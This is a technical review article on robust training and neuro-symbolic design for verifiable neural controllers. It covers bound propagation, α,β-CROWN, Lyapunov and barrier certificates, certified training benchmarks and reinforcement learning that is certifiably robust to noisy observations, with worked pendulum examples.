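# Robust training and neuro-symbolic design for verifiable neural controllers

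## What it means to verify a neural controller, and why it is hard

A neural controller is a neural network that chooses the actions of a physical or simulated system, such as the torque of a motor, the steering angle of a car, or the turn an aircraft should make to avoid another. Engineers also call it a policy, especially when it is trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. Verifying a controller means proving that a property holds for every state in a stated region, whereas testing covers only the states that were tried. For example, a proof might show that a car never touches the wall from any starting point in its lane.

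Researchers make neural controllers easier to verify in two broad ways. Robust training changes how the network learns so that a verifier can compute tight bounds on its behaviour. Neuro-symbolic design uses rules, programs, decision trees or tables to do part of the network's work or check its output.

### The closed loop

A simple example is a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. Its state x consists of its angle θ from the vertical, in radians, and its angular velocity ω. At each step, the controller π, a neural network, takes the state as input and outputs a torque u. In units that make mass, length and gravity equal to one, and with a time step of 0.1, a simple model of the motion is θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1·ω(t) and ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.1·(sin θ(t) + u(t)). These equations define the dynamics f. The controller and dynamics together form the closed loop x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), so each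 output of the network affects its later inputs.

For small lean angles, sin θ is nearly θ, and we can replace the network with a simple formula for u. This keeps the arithmetic below short enough to check by hand.

### One decision and a whole trajectory

The requirement that the torque always push against the lean concerns one decision at a time. The rule u = −2θ meets it in every state but still fails to balance the pendulum. Under this rule the next state is (θ + 0.1ω, ω − 0.1θ), so θ² + ω² grows by exactly 1% at every step. Because nothing damps the motion, the pendulum swings back and forth through the upright position, a little wider each time. Checking single decisions cannot reveal this failure, because the property does not include the dynamics.

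*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the two kinds of property step-wise and multi-step. In its step-wise example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and "forward" must not be the preferred action for any sensor reading within a given noise range. An ordinary network verifier can check this without a model of the robot's surroundings, which helps explain why step-wise tools are the most mature. The multi-step version requires that no trajectory from a set of starting states reaches a collision. A policy that withstands noise at each step can still violate this requirement, because small errors accumulate.

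The same gap appears in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it issues one of five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Its designers first computed the advisories as a very large table, then compressed the table by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Much early verification research used these networks as its test case, mostly with step-wise properties such as "command a turn if the intruder is ahead and approaching".

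Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the aircraft stay apart. They started from the collision states and computed backwards which earlier states could lead there. They rounded the states to a grid so that they only had to run the networks, not analyse their internals. They also assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the system's commands and an intruder that flies in a straight line. The search found near mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute, and these recurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system orders a turn back into it. Random testing rarely finds such cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average when the aircraft were at equal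 altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing.

### How a verifier bounds a network

Most verifiers compute certified bounds, which are limits that the output provably cannot exceed on a region of inputs. The method that requires the least computation, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. A minus sign turns [a, b] into [−b, −a]. The ReLU, a very common nonlinear unit, outputs max(0, x) and acts on each end separately. This procedure is sound, meaning that the true outputs always lie inside the computed range, but the range may be far too wide. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with x − x. The value is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] the interval rules return [−1, 1],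 because they treat the two copies of x as if they varied independently.

The same loss can separate two networks that compute an identical function. On the inputs [−1, 1], compare

- a two-ReLU network, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), and
- a one-ReLU network, 1 − ReLU(−x).

Both networks equal x + 1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so the true range of each is [0, 1]. For the two-ReLU network, interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for ReLU(x + 1) and [0, 1] for ReLU(x), so it gives [−1, 2] for the difference. For the one-ReLU network, it gives [0, 1] for ReLU(−x) and the exact range, [0, 1], for the output. These bounds prove that the output is never negative for the one-ReLU network but not for the two-ReLU network, even though their outputs are identical over this input range. Baader and colleagues present a similar pair, for which interval arithmetic gives [0, 3/2] and [0, 1].

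One remedy is branch and bound, which splits the region and bounds each piece separately. Suppose the input of the two-ReLU network is split at 0. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is always 0 and the bound is [0, 1], which is exact. On [0, 1], the bound is [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2]. The combined bound is [0, 2], so the split makes the lower limit exact but doesn't improve the upper one. Further splits improve the upper limit slowly. A piece of width w to the right of 0 has the bound [1 − w, 1 + w], so proving that the output stays below 1.01 takes more than 100 pieces on [0, 1], and no finite number of pieces proves that it never exceeds 1. The number of pieces in a grid also grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. With 100 intervals per axis, a grid has 10,000 cells for the pendulum's two state variables and 10²⁴ for a system with twelve.

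The other remedy, linear relaxation, carries formulas in x through the network instead of ranges. If the input z of a ReLU can lie between a negative l and a positive u, then ReLU(z) is at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). For ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the upper bound is (x + 1)/2. ReLU(x + 1) needs no relaxation, since x + 1 is never negative there. The two-ReLU network, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), is therefore at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0. With α = 1, it is at most (x + 1) − x = 1. This gives the exact range [0, 1] without splitting, because the two copies of x can now cancel. A poor choice of slope loosens the bound, and with α = 0 the upper limit returns to 2.

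How easy a network is to verify therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. Baader and colleagues prove that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the true range. Their theorem does not provide a way to train such a network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) show in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true property of those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The two results are compatible because the first is about whether a suitable network exists for a given function, while the second is about whether an unprovable property exists for a given network. According to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks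 under Convex Relaxations*, tighter relaxations can allow exact analysis of exponentially more networks that encode the same function. For certain simple functions of several variables, however, even the tightest method that relaxes each neuron separately cannot exactly analyse any network that encodes them.

### Exact answers and their price

An exact method would avoid this looseness. Each ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear, and a linear program can check the property. The difficulty is the number of patterns, since one ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, more than 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' exact solver *Reluplex* (2017) was tested on ACAS Xu and could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

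Verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with a single layer by building networks that encode logic problems already known to be hard. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a step missing from an earlier proof and shows that the problem remains hard when all units are ReLUs.

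These statements describe the worst case, and other networks can be much easier to verify. In the two-ReLU network above, ReLU(x + 1) stays on over the whole region and only ReLU(x) switches. A ReLU that never switches inside the region needs neither relaxation nor a case split. The verifier therefore has few patterns to examine if few units switch, however large the network is.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques, and many of the experiments on neural controllers rely on it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it works on a control problem. The user writes the quantity in question as one function built from elementary operations, with the network, the dynamics and any certificate inside it, and names a box of states on which it must stay positive. The tool then proceeds in three stages:

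1. A gradient search looks for a state that violates the property. If it finds one, the property is false and the run ends.
2. A single pass of linear relaxation, from the output back to the input, produces a lower bound. The pass costs about as much as computing a gradient. If the bound is positive on the whole box, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise the tool splits the box, bounds the pieces in parallel and splits again those that remain open. A common heuristic cuts along the axis where the linear bound varies most. The search for violations continues inside the pieces.

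In α,β-CROWN, α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU, which the tool optimises, and β stands for multipliers that account for splits of individual units. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of subproblems at once. If a run reaches its time limit, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails. The bounds are also differentiable in the network's weights, so training can improve the bounds themselves rather than the error at sampled points. This is called certified training.

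Li and colleagues developed α,β-CROWN, so their tutorial's praise of its speed needs an independent check. Marzari and colleagues provide one for step-wise properties. On four tasks, ACAS, CartPole, LunarLander and an aircraft rejoining problem, tools that propagate bounds overtook exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN was among those that scaled best. All the policies were plain ReLU networks with a few discrete actions.

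### Reachable sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Verifying a property of a whole trajectory requires including the dynamics. The direct way is to encode all T steps in one formula, but this takes T copies of the network, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) warns that the formula can become intractable. Three other tools are common, and they prove different things.

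A reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can occupy at a given time. If an enclosure of this set never meets the unsafe states up to step 50, the system is safe for 50 steps from any of the chosen starting states, but this guarantee does not cover later steps. Verification can also work backwards from the unsafe states, as Bak and Tran did, to find which starting states are dangerous.

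The enclosure usually grows too large over time. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that each output bound becomes the next input bound, so looseness compounds. For example, adding a brake to the pendulum's control rule, u = −2θ − 2ω, makes the next state (θ + 0.1ω, −0.1θ + 0.8ω) for small leans, and the pendulum settles upright. Suppose the analysis starts from all states with θ and ω between −0.1 and 0.1 and encloses the result in a new axis-aligned box after each step. After 100 steps, the box includes leans of about 7 radians, more than a full turn, while every true trajectory is within 0.0001 radian of the vertical. The true set is a tilted, shrinking shape, and each new box adds corners that no trajectory visits. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe how tool builders have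 tried to reduce this "wrapping effect" with more flexible shapes and polynomial approximations of the network.

A Lyapunov function proves convergence without following trajectories. It is an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. For the braked pendulum, V = 3θ² + 2θω + ω² works. One step changes it by −0.19θ² + 0.02θω − 0.17ω², which is negative everywhere except at the target, and V falls by at least 4% each time. The more obvious candidate θ² + ω² fails because it rises by 1% in one step when the pendulum starts at rest at a lean. A candidate can therefore fail even when the controller is stable, and much of the work is finding a V that fits.

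For a real network, V usually decreases only in part of the state space, because motors have limits. The certified region is then the set of states inside a box where V(x) < ρ. It lies within the region of attraction, the set of all starting states that converge. To handle the certified region with a verifier that accepts only boxes, Li and colleagues have it prove that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases and the next state remains in the box.

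A barrier function proves that trajectories never cross from safe to unsafe states. For the braked pendulum, B = V − 0.5 shows that the lean stays under 0.5 radian. V is never less than 2θ², so the lean is below 0.5 wherever B is negative, and B stays negative because V only falls. A pendulum at rest with a lean of 0.4 has V = 0.48, so B is negative and the proof covers it. With the same lean and an outward velocity of 0.5, V is 1.13 and the proof no longer applies, so the barrier has to depend on velocity as well as position. In general, a barrier function does not prove that the system ever reaches its target.

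No algorithm can answer every verification question about closed-loop systems. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that even for a linear system with a ReLU controller, no algorithm can decide in every case whether all starting states lead to the target. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that with nonlinear dynamics, safety over a fixed period is already undecidable regardless of the controller, so tools compute sound enclosures instead. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) shows that verification is also undecidable for controllers with memory, because a recurrent network can simulate any computer program. Practical methods therefore leave some true properties unproved, and aim to reduce their number.

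### What "easier to verify" can mean

Papers on verifiable controllers report several quantities under this heading, and a method can improve one of them while it worsens another.

- Verification time is how long a given verifier needs for a given property. It depends on the hardware, the settings and the time limit. The annual VNN-COMP competition holds these conditions level: Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on 8 teams, 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks and machines of equal cost, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, continue the series. Multi-step properties have no comparable standard benchmarks.
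- The size of the certified region is the volume of states for which the proof succeeded. It means most beside an estimate of the true region of attraction.
- The largest tolerated perturbation is the greatest sensor error or disturbance under which the property remains provable.
- The share of cases proved counts successes among many test states or properties, or the part of a region that an analysis covers. It trades against time. For a vertical collision-avoidance network, Marzari and colleagues list an exact method that mapped all the unsafe inputs in 6,352 seconds and an approximate one that covered 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds.
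- Performance given up is the loss in reward, accuracy or control effort against a controller trained without regard to proof. Without this figure the others can mislead: a network that outputs zero torque everywhere has perfectly tight bounds, and the pendulum falls over.

### Where the symbolic part goes

In a neuro-symbolic controller the explicit part can replace the network, guard it or call it.

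In replacement, the network is used only during design, and a decision tree, a short program or a finite table controls the system. For the pendulum, this could be a tree that checks the sign of the lean, then the speed, and picks one of a few torques. Bak and Tran take a similar approach by rounding the states, because a network that receives only rounded states behaves like a large table. They proved the rounded collision-avoidance system safe for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks.

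A shield checks each action the network proposes at run time and replaces it with a safe one where necessary. On the pendulum, it might predict the next state and override any torque that would take V above a set level. The network can be any size because the guarantee depends on the check. But the check must be correct, and if it relies on a learned barrier or Lyapunov function, someone has to verify that function too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods shift the burden of verification without removing it, and find that shields have worked mainly in small, discrete problems.

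When the symbolic part calls the network, an ordinary program makes the decisions and the network supplies a value that is hard to compute by rule, such as the pendulum's lean estimated from a camera image. Manganaris and colleagues describe a search method for autonomous driving systems of this type, which alternates between looking for violations in the conventional control code and looking for errors in the perception network. A proof about the program needs an assumption about how wrong the network's estimate can be. For images, that assumption is difficult to justify because nobody has a formula for every picture a camera might take of a pendulum leaning at 0.1 radian.

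## Training a network on certified bounds

Researchers developed certified training mainly on image classifiers. The property to prove for these networks is local, meaning that the network must keep the correct label when every pixel may change by up to a radius ε. Methods for controllers use the same calculation.

### One training step

Consider a small classifier with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes:

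- p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- q = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- m = p − 2q

The output m is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's, so the predicted label is right whenever m is positive. At the training point (1, 0.5), p is 1.5, q is 0 and the margin is 1.5. With ε = 0.1, training has to cover the whole box where x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) sends this box through the network layer by layer. For a linear layer, IBP can track the centre and half-width of each range. It passes the centres through the layer like an ordinary input, then multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights and sums them. The input of p therefore has centre 1.5 and half-width 0.2, and the input of q has centre 0 and half-width 0.3. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives [1.3, 1.7] for p and [0, 0.3] for q. The margin is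 smallest when p is low and q is high, so it is at least 1.3 − 2·0.3 = 0.7. Since this bound is positive, it proves the label for the whole box.

The training loss falls as the margin grows. For two classes, the usual choice is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and its value at the training point is 0.201. The IBP loss uses the certified margin of 0.7 in the same formula, which gives 0.403. The true worst case is at the corner (1.1, 0.4), where the margin is 0.9 and the loss is 0.341. IBP overestimates this loss because it combines the lowest p with the highest q, which occur at different corners of the box. With more than two classes, the method bounds the margin over each rival class and combines these bounds in the standard cross-entropy loss.

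Training then backpropagates through the bounds and adjusts the weights to raise the certified margin. In the bound, the weight −2 on q multiplies 0.3, the top of q's range, so the gradient moves that weight towards zero. Ordinary training would not change it in this step, because q is 0 at the training point. The gradient also lowers the input of q. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 on all six weights raises the certified margin from 0.7 to about 0.97 and lowers the top of q's range from 0.3 to 0.21.

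In a large network the initial bounds are so wide that this loss is hard to minimise from the start. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original remedy, which increases ε gradually from 0 and uses the loss

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss),

with κ falling from 1 to 0 as ε grows. Later methods also start from small random weights that keep the bounds from exploding. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained for 160 passes through the data at the smaller of two radii. The first pass used the ordinary loss and the radius then grew for 80 passes.

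### Mixing certified and adversarial losses

Adversarial training searches the box for a damaging input and trains on the loss there, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In the example, this loss would reach 0.341 if the search found the corner (1.1, 0.4). The resulting networks resist attacks well but are very hard to verify. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where each pixel may move by two of its 255 brightness steps, one of De Palma's adversarially trained networks kept the correct label under a strong attack on 73% of the test images. Branch and bound could prove the network robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

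Most of the recent methods therefore combine the two losses. The simplest combination, called MTL-IBP, is

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

The weight α runs from 0 for pure adversarial training to 1 for pure IBP, and is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.372. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 with ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 with ε = 8/255, so a very small weight on the certified term is enough at the smaller radius. Two related methods interpolate at other points in the calculation. CC-IBP averages the adversarial and certified margins before computing the loss, and SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around the adversarial input.

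When α is below 1, the mixed loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not certify the network, and a separate verifier has to do so after training. Networks trained this way are also harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for ε = 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, a linear relaxation method, without branch and bound. CROWN certified 53.2% of the test images for the IBP network, and attacks showed that no verifier could have certified more than 57.5%. For the MTL-IBP network, it certified 50.1%, out of a possible 68.8%. The advantage of the mixed loss appears only with branch and bound, which had certified 63.2% in the original publication. Anyone who needs a fast proof may therefore prefer the IBP network.

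### What training changes in the network

Training on bounds narrows the set of outputs the verifier must check, as the example showed. It can also reduce the number of undecided ReLUs, which are those that can switch inside the box. In the example, p is always on and q is undecided.

Xiao and colleagues proposed a loss that directly encourages ReLU stability, meaning that each ReLU stays on or stays off throughout the box. A penalty called IBP-R has a similar effect. For each ReLU with input range [l, u], where l < 0 < u, it adds u|l|, which is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its linear upper bound. ReLUs that never switch add nothing. Results for IBP-R depend strongly on the radius. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, adding it to adversarial training gave 60.8% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, close to that of the best methods. At 8/255, the best published certified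 accuracy for IBP-R is 27.6%, well below the 35.0% of plain IBP.

Training can also make weights suit a particular verifier. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues show in *T4V* how weights of mixed sign widen interval bounds. Suppose two inputs lie in [−0.01, 0.01], one linear layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the next computes 5a − 3b. The result is −4x₁ − 4x₂, so its true range is [−0.08, 0.08]. Interval arithmetic bounds a by [−0.02, 0.02] and b by [−0.06, 0.06], which gives [−0.28, 0.28] for the result. Lin and colleagues prove that this widening never occurs in a chain of linear layers if all weights within each layer have the same sign. Their training method therefore penalises negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones.

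Lin and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On the digits, the share of images that the verifier settled within a minute rose to as much as 90% for networks with two hidden layers. A light penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but heavier ones reduced it much more, and with five layers the results varied widely between training runs. Because the settled images include those for which the verifier found a counterexample, Lin and colleagues also attacked the networks to check that they had not become easier to verify merely by becoming fragile. A network with no negative weights is also limited in what it can compute, because no output can fall when an input rises. Such a network can't swing a pendulum up, which requires pushing with the motion at the bottom and against it near the top.

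Set-based training, developed by Koller, Ladner and Althoff, changes the shape of the set instead of the signs of the weights. It represents the possible values in each layer as a zonotope, which is a centre plus multiples of shared variables that each range over [−1, 1]. In the example from *T4V*, x₁ = 0.01s and x₂ = 0.01t, where s and t are the shared variables. Then a = 0.01s + 0.01t and b = 0.03s + 0.03t. Because a and b share these variables, their terms partly cancel in 5a − 3b = −0.04s − 0.04t, which has the exact range [−0.08, 0.08]. An undecided ReLU still needs an approximation, and the zonotope includes the approximation error as an additional variable. The training loss combines the ordinary error with a penalty on the size of the output set.

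### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Experiments have often found that training with box bounds produces better networks than training with zonotopes or linear relaxations, even though these usually give tighter bounds. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) summarise two explanations in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

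Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to the optimisation. Training needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights, and tighter relaxations can make the loss jump. For example, a common rule for the lower line of an undecided ReLU picks slope 1 if its input range reaches further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. When a small weight update moves the range from [−1, 1.01] to [−1.01, 1], the slope drops from 1 to 0 and the bound can jump. Interval bounds don't involve a choice of slope, so they don't jump in this way.

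The other explanation concerns the trained network. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training improves "propagation tightness", which means that the bounds loosen less as they pass through the layers. Training with tighter relaxations doesn't have this effect, perhaps because these methods already compensate for weights that would loosen the bounds, so there is less pressure during training to remove them.

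Melis and colleagues write that tighter relaxations consistently do worse, but the newest measurements are less uniform. CROWN-IBP computes intermediate bounds with intervals and only the final bound with a linear relaxation. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP certified 60.9% of images at ε = 2/255, and plain IBP certified 56.0%. At ε = 8/255, IBP was slightly ahead, with 35.4% against 34.4%. The best settings for CROWN-IBP also kept some weight on the tighter bound at the small radius and almost none at the large one. Because CROWN-IBP still uses intervals for most of the network, this comparison does not show how a fully linear relaxation would do. But it suggests that the paradox depends on the size of the box, which matters for controllers because their regions are large. None of this applies to verification after training, when the weights are fixed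 and tighter bounds are more useful.

### The cost in accuracy

Researchers report two accuracies on image benchmarks. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within ε alters the label. Improving one usually lowers the other, and results are difficult to compare because researchers have chosen different balances between the two.

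CTBench, a benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev published in 2025, tuned each method by grid search, with up to 250 evaluations. Kaulen and colleagues report that this tuning often favoured certified accuracy. They instead searched for the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, with 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The 2026 column shows one point from each range, chosen to compare well with the CTBench result. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

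| Benchmark and radius | Method | CTBench (2025) | Retuned (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
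| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

For comparison, De Palma's adversarially trained networks reached ordinary accuracies of 88%, 78% and 47% on the three benchmarks. Training for provability thus lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 8 points at the small radius and more than 20 at the large one, where the verifier can still prove robustness for only about a third of the images.

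The mixed losses clearly help at small radii. At 8/255, all four methods end within about one percentage point of each other in certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. This type of network may be what limits accuracy. De Palma reports that SortNet, whose output can never change by more than its input does, reached 54.8% ordinary and 40.4% certified accuracy on the same task.

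Tuning accounts for some of the differences that earlier papers attributed to their methods. SABR gained more than 11 points of ordinary accuracy and 6 of certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from tuning alone. The figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. They treat differences of less than half a point as noise.

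The newest gains come from distillation, in which a network learns partly from another's outputs or internal values. De Palma used adversarially trained networks as teachers and added a loss term that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. Averaged over six runs at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, only ordinary accuracy improved clearly. Melis and colleagues instead train the student to match the teacher's class probabilities and keep a separate IBP term. In a common set-up, they report up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than from matching internal values.

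On a larger task, ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method reached 28.6% ordinary accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy. Training took about four days on one graphics processor, and verification took about twelve days. Part of the verification time may be avoidable. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the final set of best trade-offs did not change.

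### From images to states

A certificate for an image covers a small box around one data point. With ε = 2/255, the box spans about one sixty-fourth of each pixel's range, which is small enough that many ReLUs can stay active or stay inactive throughout it. Covering a controller's whole state region with boxes of the same relative width takes 64² = 4,096 boxes for the pendulum. The number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as with any grid. Certifying only sampled states would leave gaps between the boxes. De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow to run on individual inputs in real time, so checking each new state during operation isn't practical either.

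A classifier can score well even if it fails on some inputs, and 64% certified accuracy is close to the best result on CIFAR-10. A stability proof must cover every box, because a single unproved one may contain a state from which the Lyapunov function V rises.

The decrease in V is also harder to prove than a classifier's margin. Training can push the correct class well ahead of its rivals, but the decrease shrinks to zero at the target. For the braked pendulum of the previous section, starting at rest, V falls by 0.0019 in one step from a lean of 0.1 radian and by only 0.000019 from a lean of 0.01. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance in the condition for this reason. V before the step and V after it also depend on the same state, and interval arithmetic can't cancel what they share. In a box extending 0.01 in each direction around a lean of 0.1 at rest, it gives V a range of about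 0.022 to 0.039, which is more than eight times as wide as the decrease to be proved.

Lin and colleagues leave closed loops to future work. They warn that verification over many steps is likely to fail if the controller is not robust, even when the network alone is easy to verify.

Many controllers have few inputs, which makes it practical to split the input box into smaller ones. This works for a pendulum with two inputs but is impractical for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072. CT-BaB splits the state region during training, while set-based reinforcement learning uses small boxes around individual observations, as the image methods do.

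## Reinforcement learning with certified robustness to noisy observations

A controller acts on sensor readings, which are never exact. The usual model allows each component of every observation to differ from the true state by up to ε. The controller chooses its action based on the inaccurate reading, but the system's next state depends on that action and the true state. Researchers treat the errors as if an adversary chose them to lower the reward. This is useful even when there is no real attacker. Marzari and colleagues point out that the uncertainty often comes from noisy perception or state estimation.

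The braked pendulum, with torque u = −2θ − 2ω, shows how the errors feed back. If both readings are too low by ε, the torque is 4ε too high, which changes the velocity by only 0.4ε in one step. But if the error persists, the pendulum settles at a lean of 4ε instead of upright. For small leans, no other sequence of errors within ε can push the pendulum further if it starts at rest. A certificate may limit the change in a single action, the loss at a single step, or the reward lost over a whole run, and these are very different guarantees.

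### Bounding an action, a step or a return

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) formalised the threat as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This extends the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, with a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent in state s. Simply training on attacked observations often made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. The problem is also harder in principle, because sometimes no policy that relies only on the current observation is best in every state.

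Their method rests on a theorem. The worst adversary can reduce the expected discounted return from any state by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D,

where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D measures how much an allowed error can change the policy's distribution over actions. D is a total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

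With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 19,802·R. Two returns cannot differ by more than 200·R, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a policy that draws one action from a normal distribution, D stays that small only if noise shifts the mean action by less than about 2.5% of the standard deviation. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to penalise changes in the action during training than as a certificate of the return. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the penalty depends on the squared shift in the mean action, and bound propagation can give an upper bound on its worst case over B(s).

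*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the agent and training an adversary against it. A learned adversary can be stronger than a hand-designed attack, but there is no proof that it is the strongest possible.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) introduced RADIAL-RL, which works with the training loss at a single step. Like certified training of classifiers, it minimises a weighted sum of the standard loss and a second term, here called the adversarial loss.

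*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes two versions of the adversarial loss for DQN, an algorithm whose network estimates a value for each of a few discrete actions. One is a strict upper bound on the loss under any error within ε. The other computes interval bounds on the action values and penalises their overlap. If the lowest possible value of one action exceeds the highest possible value of every other, noise within ε can't change which action is chosen. The overlap penalty worked better in experiments.

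Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, bound the reward over several steps. Their method, CAROL, learns a model of the environment and passes intervals through the policy and the model in turn. In their example, the state starts at 1 and the policy sets the action equal to the observed state. The reward is the state plus the action, and so is the next state, apart from random noise with mean zero. Without observation errors, the expected reward over two steps is 2 + 4 = 6. If each observation may be off by 0.5, the bounds are as follows:

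- The first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the expected second state lie in [1.5, 2.5].
- The second observation and action lie in [1, 3], so the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5].
- The expected total lies in [4, 8].

CAROL penalises the gap between the ordinary reward and the lower bound, here 6 − 4 = 2, and raises the penalty's weight while the gap exceeds a chosen limit.

The resulting certificate is probabilistic, because the learned model may be wrong, and it applies to an average over sampled starting states. The theorem that extends it to the real environment subtracts a correction proportional to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, where T is the number of steps and δ is the chance that the model's error exceeds its measured tolerance. With δ = 0.1, as in the experiments, this factor is already 0.65 after 10 steps.

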